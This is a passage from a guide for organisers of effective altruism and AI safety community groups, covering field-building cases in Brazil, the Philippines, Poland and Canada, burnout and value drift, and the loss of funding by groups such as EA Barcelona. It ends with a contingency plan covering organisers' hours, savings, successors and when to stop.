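The EA Switzerland organiser complained that even paid groups keep creating the same programmes from scratch. Nearly all offer some career advice, for instance, but they rarely tell each other how they do it. Andy's playbook recommends copying templates and asking other groups for their documents. A volunteer should probably go further and send newcomers to existing online courses and career advisers, so that the local group only has to provide what people can't get online.

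The same organiser reports that outreach about a specific cause, first AI safety and then biosecurity, worked much better at EA Switzerland than outreach about EA principles, though they call this a fuzzy data point. Still, if you mostly care about AI safety, there's little reason to start a general EA group first.

### Starting where there is no AI safety field

In 2023, a Brazilian organiser of Condor Camp, a talent-search programme for university students in Brazil, wrote advice for people starting AI safety field-building in low- and middle-income countries. The organiser recommended starting small, for example by training a few colleagues, and not advertising the project widely. They also advised asking more experienced people for criticism before putting much time into the project, and approaching senior policymakers only after building a track record and getting good feedback.

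One reason is that a poor first impression is hard to undo. An official who meets an unprepared AI safety group can turn to one of the many other groups that want to talk about AI, and may never come back. Another is that recruits may end up making AI more capable instead of safer. The organiser had met people from low- and middle-income countries who were convinced by the safety arguments, went abroad for fellowships, and then did capabilities research in AI labs. Talk of catching up with the leading countries can also encourage governments to speed up AI development.

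The organiser wondered whether field-builders should move faster while people are paying attention and the terms of the debate aren't yet settled, or stop because their work might be doing more harm than good by speeding up AI capabilities. Low- and middle-income countries also differ so much that the advice might not apply outside Brazil.

Three years later, AI risk is much more familiar. Ajay reports that a major Japanese newspaper put an AI security incident on its front page the day after it happened. In the Philippines, the AI safety group SAIPH ran a training programme for people interested in AI governance. One graduate, a legislative researcher, helped get the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, and in July 2026 the House invited SAIPH to advise on its AI bill. This fits the advice, since training gave the group a contact inside the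 legislature. But Ajay picked SAIPH as an example of success, and groups that tried the same thing and failed are harder to find.

Starting small and asking for criticism still make sense because they take so little effort. Waiting to talk to policymakers is now riskier, since many governments are writing AI laws and a consultation may close long before a new group has a track record. A good compromise is to answer public consultations straight away, with a short submission that an experienced person has checked, and leave private meetings with ministers for later.

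### A volunteer group in Poland

AI Safety Poland (2026) describes how two people from the Polish EA community started a Slack workspace in 2025. The director of EA Poland supported them, and two researchers joined. One, based in London, offered career advice, and the other had good connections in Polish universities and the machine learning community. In 2025 these five people built a website and ran four online talks, a networking event at a machine learning conference and two workshops. In the first quarter of 2026 they ran five more talks, restarted a reading club and held meetups in four cities:

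| City | Date in 2026 | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 4 February | 35+, limited by the venue, with 90+ interested |
| Poznań | 25 February | About 50 |
| Kraków | 17 March | About 85 |
| Wrocław | 24 March | About 160 |

A team of volunteers drew about 330 attendances in seven weeks. In Wrocław, they reused the fourth version of the same introductory slides. BlueDot Impact approved a $4,800 grant in under two hours, mostly for five local meetups, or just under $1,000 each. Partners covered some other events, and the volunteers paid for the rest themselves. One of the founders became half-time director until the end of September 2026, with the option of going full time if the job suited him and the group found funding. Anyone thinking of copying this model could ask him how those six months went.

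The group's plan is to find talented people, convince them that AI risk is serious and neglected, and help them train for and move into AI safety jobs, mostly through existing international programmes. Nearly all of its published numbers measure the first step. It had 545 subscribers to its event calendar, and its monthly active Slack users rose from 85 in January to 120, though the group thought activity was low and depended on newcomers and a few regulars. It doesn't report how many people changed jobs. The team called career advice its most valuable work. It also planned to start collecting feedback automatically, which should eventually show whether the meetups have any effect.

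These people already had a local community and an organization to support them. *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*, an earlier Manifund proposal for student outreach in Warsaw, lists about 15 active EA Poland members in the city. EA Poland had the equivalent of two full-time staff and took on AI Safety Poland as one of its projects, so the volunteers didn't need their own legal entity. Szulc, EA Poland's director, expected to spend no more than two to four hours a week on the project in 2026. Someone alone in a small country can copy the slides and the grant application, but probably won't get 160 people.

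### A policy group in Canada

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) focused on policy from the start. When its founder began looking for people in 2022, a few dozen Canadians were interested. By 2026 the group had published three white papers and met dozens of parliamentarians and officials, and parliamentary committees had invited it to testify six times. According to AIGS, the government adopted the top recommendation from each of its first two papers. The papers may not have caused these decisions, but AIGS says few other organisations were asking for the same things, and a former Senate staffer confirmed coming across its work while employed there.

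Money was much harder to find than in Poland. A one-year grant from an EA fund paid the founder to organise a community, but American charities couldn't fund the political work, and foreign money would have made AIGS look like foreign interference. The founder worked unpaid for a time and went into debt, while a broken leg and a chronic illness slowed the work. On 1 September 2025, AIGS had nothing in the bank and owed a supplier $4,000, and all three of the founder's credit cards were at their limit. An appeal to donors raised $20,000 the next day. By 2026 AIGS had 150,000 Canadian dollars earned or pledged, more than 700 volunteer sign-ups and one full-time employee. Most volunteers could give a few hours a week, and many left when they found a job.

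AIGS approached politicians much sooner than the 2023 advice recommends, and this seems to have worked. But it consulted respected experts and wrote careful papers, and its 2025 paper was ready just as the government opened a 30-day consultation on its AI strategy. If you want to do advocacy, it helps to find out who in your own country would pay for it before you leave a job, since advocacy is much harder to fund from abroad than meetups are.

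### When to stay small, join a network or close

Hive, an online community for farmed animal advocates, suggests allowing 5 to 10 hours a week for a pilot and at least 15 to 25 to sustain a thriving community. A monthly dinner for eight friends takes far less time. If nobody else will take on a regular task and the same few people are happy with what they have, the group should probably stay small. You can test whether it has become an organisation by taking two months off, an adaptation of a test the EA Switzerland organiser applies to new organisations. If nothing happens while you're away, it isn't an organisation yet, and it's too early to announce a mentoring scheme.

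If the people you want to reach already use another community, Hive suggests that a channel or sub-group there may be enough. Similarly, if neighbouring countries have only two or three interested people each, a shared regional group makes more sense than separate national ones. *Scaling AI safety in Europe* proposes growing from local groups to national organisations and then an international network, starting with monthly calls between neighbouring organisations. These calls are worth having even if the network never forms. The European Network for AI Safety already runs monthly coordination calls and offers advice to any city or national organiser. For hands-on support, it prefers people who might eventually organise for at least 20 hours a week, though it makes exceptions for experienced professionals.

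Hive says the signs that a community should close include falling engagement after several attempts to revive it, a leader who can't continue and has no successor, and another group that now does the job better. It also recommends closing if the community keeps its organisers from more valuable work. It suggests giving members three to six months' notice, explaining the decision honestly, helping them find somewhere else to go, and considering whether a quarterly newsletter or annual reunion would be enough. It also helps to update the group's directory entry, so that the next person who searches your city doesn't wait weeks for a reply.

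## Avoiding burnout, loss of commitment and sudden loss of funding

A small group often depends on one person staying well, interested and able to pay the rent. Burnout is exhaustion that follows long periods of stress at work, usually along with cynicism about the work and a feeling of being bad at it. From outside, it is easy to confuse with loneliness or value drift, because in each case the person may stop replying to messages, but the three need different responses. A weekend conference may make a lonely organiser feel much better but leave a burnt-out one more tired. Someone who has calmly decided to care about other things may not need help at all.

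### Why lone organisers burn out

*Things EA Group Organisers Need To Hear*, by a former student organiser at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is the most detailed first-hand account. After one semester of sending newsletters and helping out, the writer was in effect co-president of the EA group and president of a new animal advocacy group, while taking five classes. Attendance fell until the writer sometimes sat alone in the office, hoping someone would drop by. The university's AI safety group boomed during the same period, and the only well-attended animal advocacy event was one the writer hadn't helped organise. The writer concluded that they themselves were the common factor in all the failures.

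The more ordinary explanations were that spring semesters are usually slow, several experienced leaders had graduated or taken time off, and the new ones needed training. Friends said at the time that it wasn't the writer's fault, but the writer couldn't believe them. A lone organiser probably has no friends who know the group well enough to say so.

Inflated expectations made the failures hurt more. People had implied to the writer that every new member meant lives saved. The writer responded by creating more forms, events and bureaucracy, and later decided that much of this wasted time. Although it never felt like saving the world, checking the inbox and getting the newsletter dates right had been more useful.

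Good results can also take years to appear, and the organiser may never hear of them. One exchange student attended EA events in Barcelona for a semester, went home, and later influenced his employer to donate €12,000.

Stopping is also harder for someone working alone. By late spring the Wisconsin organiser was depressed, sometimes lying on the floor and struggling to get up. They handed the presidency to a colleague and the newsletter to someone they had been training, and both groups finished the semester with almost no harm. The organiser's only regret about stepping back was not doing it sooner. A lone organiser with nobody to take over may have to close the group in order to rest, which gives them a strong reason to carry on for too long.

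A friend of the writer, a fellow organiser, was taking six classes and asked the writer to push him harder. He eventually had to leave EA and university for a while. He is now back at university and doing much better, but has little to do with EA. In a survey, he would look much like a case of value drift. The writer knew of at least two or three other student leaders who had bad experiences. All these people had colleagues and friends nearby, so we can't tell from their stories how often people with no colleagues burn out.

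The full-time organiser at EA Switzerland whose advice appears above found two habits helpful. The first is a monthly hour when the two-person team silently writes answers to a few prompts about how they are working together, then discusses them. This brought up small annoyances that neither would have called a meeting about. A lone organiser could try this with an organiser in another country. The second habit is writing things down early. For example, the Swiss team could write a handbook on its bank system once instead of explaining the system to each new volunteer. Putting off such jobs made them take longer.

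If you've felt low for more than a couple of weeks, it's worth seeing a doctor or therapist as well as cutting your hours. You may also find help within the movement. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which makes grants to groups and other community projects, has given Rethink Wellbeing $50,000 for a mental health programme serving about 175 people in EA.

### What is known about value drift

In 2018, someone who had spent about five years in EA counted what had happened to the people they met in their first year. The author had worked for four EA organisations and lived in four countries. The count covered 38 people who had identified with EA for at least six months, had acted on it in some way, and had stayed in close enough touch for the author to know how things turned out. The author sorted them into rough 50% and 10% groups by how much of their money or effort went to EA.

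| Starting level | People | Still at that level after five years | Share who had dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 16 | 9 | 44% |
| About 10% | 22 | 8 | 64% |
| Both | 38 | 17 | 55% |

The reported drop among the more dedicated people was about 30%, which doesn't match the counts. Perhaps that figure leaves out people who fell only as far as the 10% level. Nobody had moved up a level. Switching from one cause to another didn't count as drift.

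A drop of 55% over five years is about 15% a year. In reply, a commenter judged that about 75% of the 17 people on CEA's original team in 2011 were still highly dedicated six and a half years later, a loss of about 4% a year. Even the rough size of the problem is uncertain, because the two estimates differ so much and each relies on one person's judgment of how committed the people in a tiny sample were.

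The 2018 count provides almost no direct evidence about isolated people, because it left out anyone the author had lost touch with. It does suggest that people are at risk around major life changes, since many of those who dropped out had changed city, left university, married or had children. Another commenter pointed out that a person who moves away may do less because there are fewer projects and people around, not because their values have changed. That person may only need a remote project.

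Living near a community isn't enough to keep someone committed. A nurse practitioner who had read EA blogs for years said they had studied in Boston, which has plenty of people in EA, but never joined in. Surrounded by classmates who mostly wanted a comfortable life, they found their own values drifting the same way, and now planned to get to know people in EA in person.

A list of practical suggestions soon followed the count, though its author said they rested largely on intuition. Someone living far from others in EA can still use several of them:

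- Set up automatic monthly donations.
- Review your plans once or twice a year against what you said you wanted.
- Write to your future self, explaining why you care and which changes of mind you would consider reasonable.
- Look after your sleep and health, even when the work seems urgent.

The letter is probably the most useful of these for someone on their own, because nobody nearby will notice a slow change. You could give a copy to a friend abroad and ask them to send it back in two years.

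The list also suggests putting money in a donor-advised fund, an account that lets you give the money to charities later but not take it back. That is a poor idea for anyone living on one-year grants, who should build up savings first.

It's also worth telling your contacts once a year that you are still interested. One parent in EA worried about missing opportunities that spread by word of mouth, because people kept assuming that having a baby meant no longer caring about impact. People could easily assume the same of someone who has moved to a country with no group.

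### How EA Barcelona lost its funding

EAIF funded EA Barcelona from May 2023 to December 2025 through three grants covering less than 1.2 full-time equivalents. Brennan and Anthony's *The reality of long-term EA community building* reports that the group grew from a handful of participants at the start of 2023 to about 20 active members by the end of that year, 37 by the end of 2024 and 50 by the end of 2025. It also helped to start or relaunch groups elsewhere in Spain, and in 2025 it co-organised the first national retreat, for 22 people. Members went on to jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Good Food Institute.

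In late October 2025, EAIF told the organisers that they no longer met its funding bar and advised them not to apply again in 2026. It also cut their budget for September to December, some of which they had already spent or committed. The organisers spent nearly a month negotiating an exit grant to cover work until the end of the year. They think this was unintentional and happened because EAIF processed their application in the middle of a grant period.

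They then drafted a plan for a national organisation, applied unsuccessfully to Meta Charity Funders (a donor group that funds this kind of work), approached CEA and Coefficient Giving (the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), and looked into crowdfunding. By early January they had decided that searching for months more would be too risky for them personally. Brennan had already spent almost three years on yearly grants, with one to three months of uncertainty before each renewal.

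The group planned to continue in 2026 with volunteers, weekly announcements, coworking and socials, and to pass its knowledge and materials to groups in Madrid and Barcelona. The organisers expected the group to lose momentum and probably shrink.

It's hard to judge whether EAIF made a mistake. The number of highly engaged members rose from about 12 at the end of 2023 to about 20 two years later, or roughly four a year, and nobody knows how many of them would have become highly engaged without the group. But the short notice and the cut to the current budget did harm regardless of the group's impact, and the organisers could have done little to prevent either by running better events.

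### Earlier cuts in Poland, the Philippines and New Zealand

Brennan and Anthony looked at three national groups that had lost EAIF money before them, and concluded that all three had more warning than they did. The groups' own accounts suggest the difference was sometimes small.

| Group | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EA Poland | Grant extension refused about September 2023, with money until about January | Individual donations, local grants and Coefficient Giving |
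| EA Philippines | Told in August 2023, a month before the grant ended, then given two months' exit money | New directors and several funders |
| EA New Zealand | Money until October 2024 | A one-year grant from Meta Charity Funders |
| EA Barcelona | Told in late October 2025, with money until December | Volunteers |

EA Poland called its funding cut unexpected. In November 2023, it had two months of funding left for a team of three. It raised nearly $10,000 from individuals in a month, but at the end of May it was still $19,000 short of its 2024 budget. In Poland, 25 people giving $100 a month could pay for one staff member, including taxes.

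According to EA Philippines, EAIF said it was very short of money and couldn't fund projects it would have funded in the past. It didn't evaluate the group's work in depth because it didn't expect to offer another grant anyway. The board then hired two half-time directors, who had to raise their own salaries at hourly rates 40% lower than before. They succeeded, and in its progress report for April 2024 to March 2025, the group says it found several funders and beat its budget target. The organisation survived partly by replacing its leaders, so its example offers little reassurance to an organiser who needs the salary.

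EAIF funded EA NZ's one manager for two years before the group's project to encourage effective donations fell outside the fund's scope. EA NZ probably had the most time to adjust, since Brennan and Anthony date the cuts to late 2023. After the new grant arrived, optional tips from people donating to charity through EA NZ covered about 10% of its monthly costs, which helps but is far too little to fund a group alone.

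### What organisers and funders say about each other

Organisers complain most about funders' feedback. Brennan and Anthony say EAIF gave no concrete reason for its decision, so they had to guess from other groups' experience. They suspect funders prefer structured courses that lead visibly to jobs at priority organisations. One of them later recalled that the person assessing their grant had mentioned, almost in passing, that the assessment method probably wasn't the right one. Organisers also worry that funders reward groups whose results are easy to count and undervalue years of introductions and conversations. But the Barcelona organisers had no clear answer when a reader asked how they would measure their own added impact, and a funder with limited money can't take the value of those conversations on trust.

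Applicants have long complained about how little feedback grantmakers give. The founder of EA Romania writes in *Grantmakers should give more feedback* that they went to EAIF's office hours at a 2022 conference for more detail on an application and found many others with the same frustration. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* says that grantmakers are extremely busy and that detailed feedback is rarely worth their time. It adds that they usually reject projects because of the applicant or a poor fit between the person and the project, which is awkward to put in an email. In *Making it easier for decision-makers to give feedback*, a CEA staff member who also advises EA Funds broadly agrees that feedback takes time and is awkward to give, despite having once been desperate for feedback on their own rejections.

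These are fair reasons for sending a short reply to a stranger whose first application fails, but they are much weaker when a fund stops funding a group after nearly three years. There are few such groups, and an hour spent explaining the decision could save the organisers months of guessing.

EAIF's finances are also unsteady. In November 2024, Besceli (2024) announced in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* that the fund had enough money for the applications it was getting. Less than six months later, EAIF (2025) was asking for donations to avoid raising its bar for grants again. By November 2025, according to *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (Besceli, 2025), it needed another $1.9 million to give about $2.8 million in 2026, as much as it gave in 2025. EA groups received 26% of its grants in 2024. At that share, $2.8 million would provide about $730,000 for all the groups it supports worldwide,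 so a good group can lose its grant simply because EAIF is short of money.

One experienced organiser guessed that fewer than 50 people in the world earn their main income from building communities around EA's general principles, and that perhaps fewer than 30 have done so for over two years. It makes more sense to treat such a job as temporary than as a career.

### Where groups can apply now

CEA's Community Building Grants (CBG) programme has funded professional city and national groups since 2018. In March 2026, Naomi N announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that EA Funds, the part of CEA that includes EAIF, would take over evaluating these grants. Funding continues, but CEA has stopped holding regular check-ins with grantees and producing new resources for them. The grantees' retreat won't continue in its old form, though a broader event was being organised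 independently of CEA. Grantees now run their own coordination calls and Slack space.

CEA wants to focus on programmes it can repeat in many places. It tried to write a standard playbook for these groups, but the best groups work in different ways and depend heavily on their leaders. CEA also thinks most of the programme's value comes from the grants themselves.

Naomi N concedes that the change has drawbacks. Some grantees had asked for more support, and losing it may make good organisers harder to find and keep. Groups may learn less from each other. Organisers will also see less of how funders make decisions, so good ideas may go unfunded and refusals may surprise organisers more, which looks like a serious problem after what happened in Barcelona.

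The programme supports 11 groups and remains closed to new ones. Ten are EA groups in Australia, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, New York and Washington DC, and the other is AI Safety India, the only one in a low- or middle-income country. Everyone else can apply to EAIF for salaries and to CEA's Group Support Grants for running costs. Group Support Grants are the better first option for a volunteer who needs to hire a room and buy snacks.

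EAIF has been changing too. In spring 2026, EA Funds advertised for a full-time head of EAIF, who would also run the CBG programme. Its director admitted that some applicants had waited too long for decisions, and left the new head to decide the fund's focus. CEA expected to settle the long-term structure of the CBG programme by late 2026 or early 2027. Anyone planning an application should check whether CEA has announced its decision and ask whether the fund still supports groups like theirs.

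Organisers in low- and middle-income countries should also be wary of unpaid work that seems to promise a grant. One person who had watched several organisers get into difficulty warned that larger organisations with nobody in a region ask local organisers to recommend candidates, or send people to them for career chats. Organisers naturally take this as a sign that funding will follow, but it may not. One of the Barcelona organisers said something similar had happened to them. A few such calls are a reasonable favour. If an organisation wants them every month, you can ask whether it will pay. If it won't, you can limit the calls to a number you would be happy to do even if you never got a grant.

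### A plan to make before you need it

Most of this takes an afternoon to set up, and it's much easier to do while things are going well.

| What to do | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Set a monthly limit on hours and drop whatever doesn't fit | Judgement. Organisers' accounts support doing less, but give no safe number |
| Talk to another organiser every month, including about how you are | Reported experience in a two-person team. Doing it at a distance is judgement |
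| Keep about six months' living costs, or another source of income | Reported experience of short notice and late decisions. The six months is judgement |
| Approach a second funder before the first grant is half over | Reported experience in Barcelona and the Philippines. The timing is judgement |
| Name a successor and give them a real task now | Reported experience in Wisconsin |
| Agree in advance when you will stop | Judgement |

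The hours limit only works if you drop work that would exceed it. If you allow yourself ten hours a month and a talk would take eight, holding the talk means skipping the newsletter.

Six months of savings would cover the longest wait for renewal in Barcelona and leave some time to look for a job. Funders can pay late even after approving a grant. EA Funds (2025) paused payments for June and July 2025, although it kept evaluating applications. If you can't save enough for six months, a part-time job is safer than a full-time grant. Volunteers with other jobs can ignore most of the advice about funders, but they still need a successor.

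You could prepare a successor by asking one regular to run the next meetup without you, then giving them access to the mailing list and two pages of notes on the venue, the accounts and the people who usually come. If nobody is willing, you can ask an organiser in a neighbouring country to look after the mailing list if you stop.

Conditions for stopping should be specific enough that a friend could tell whether you have met them. For example, you might decide to stop holding events if fewer than four people come to three meetings in a row, if you work more hours than you planned for three months in a row, or if you have no new grant eight weeks before the old one ends. You can send the list to the organiser you talk to each month and ask them to tell you when you have met a condition, since by then you may be too tired or too attached to the group to bring it up yourself.
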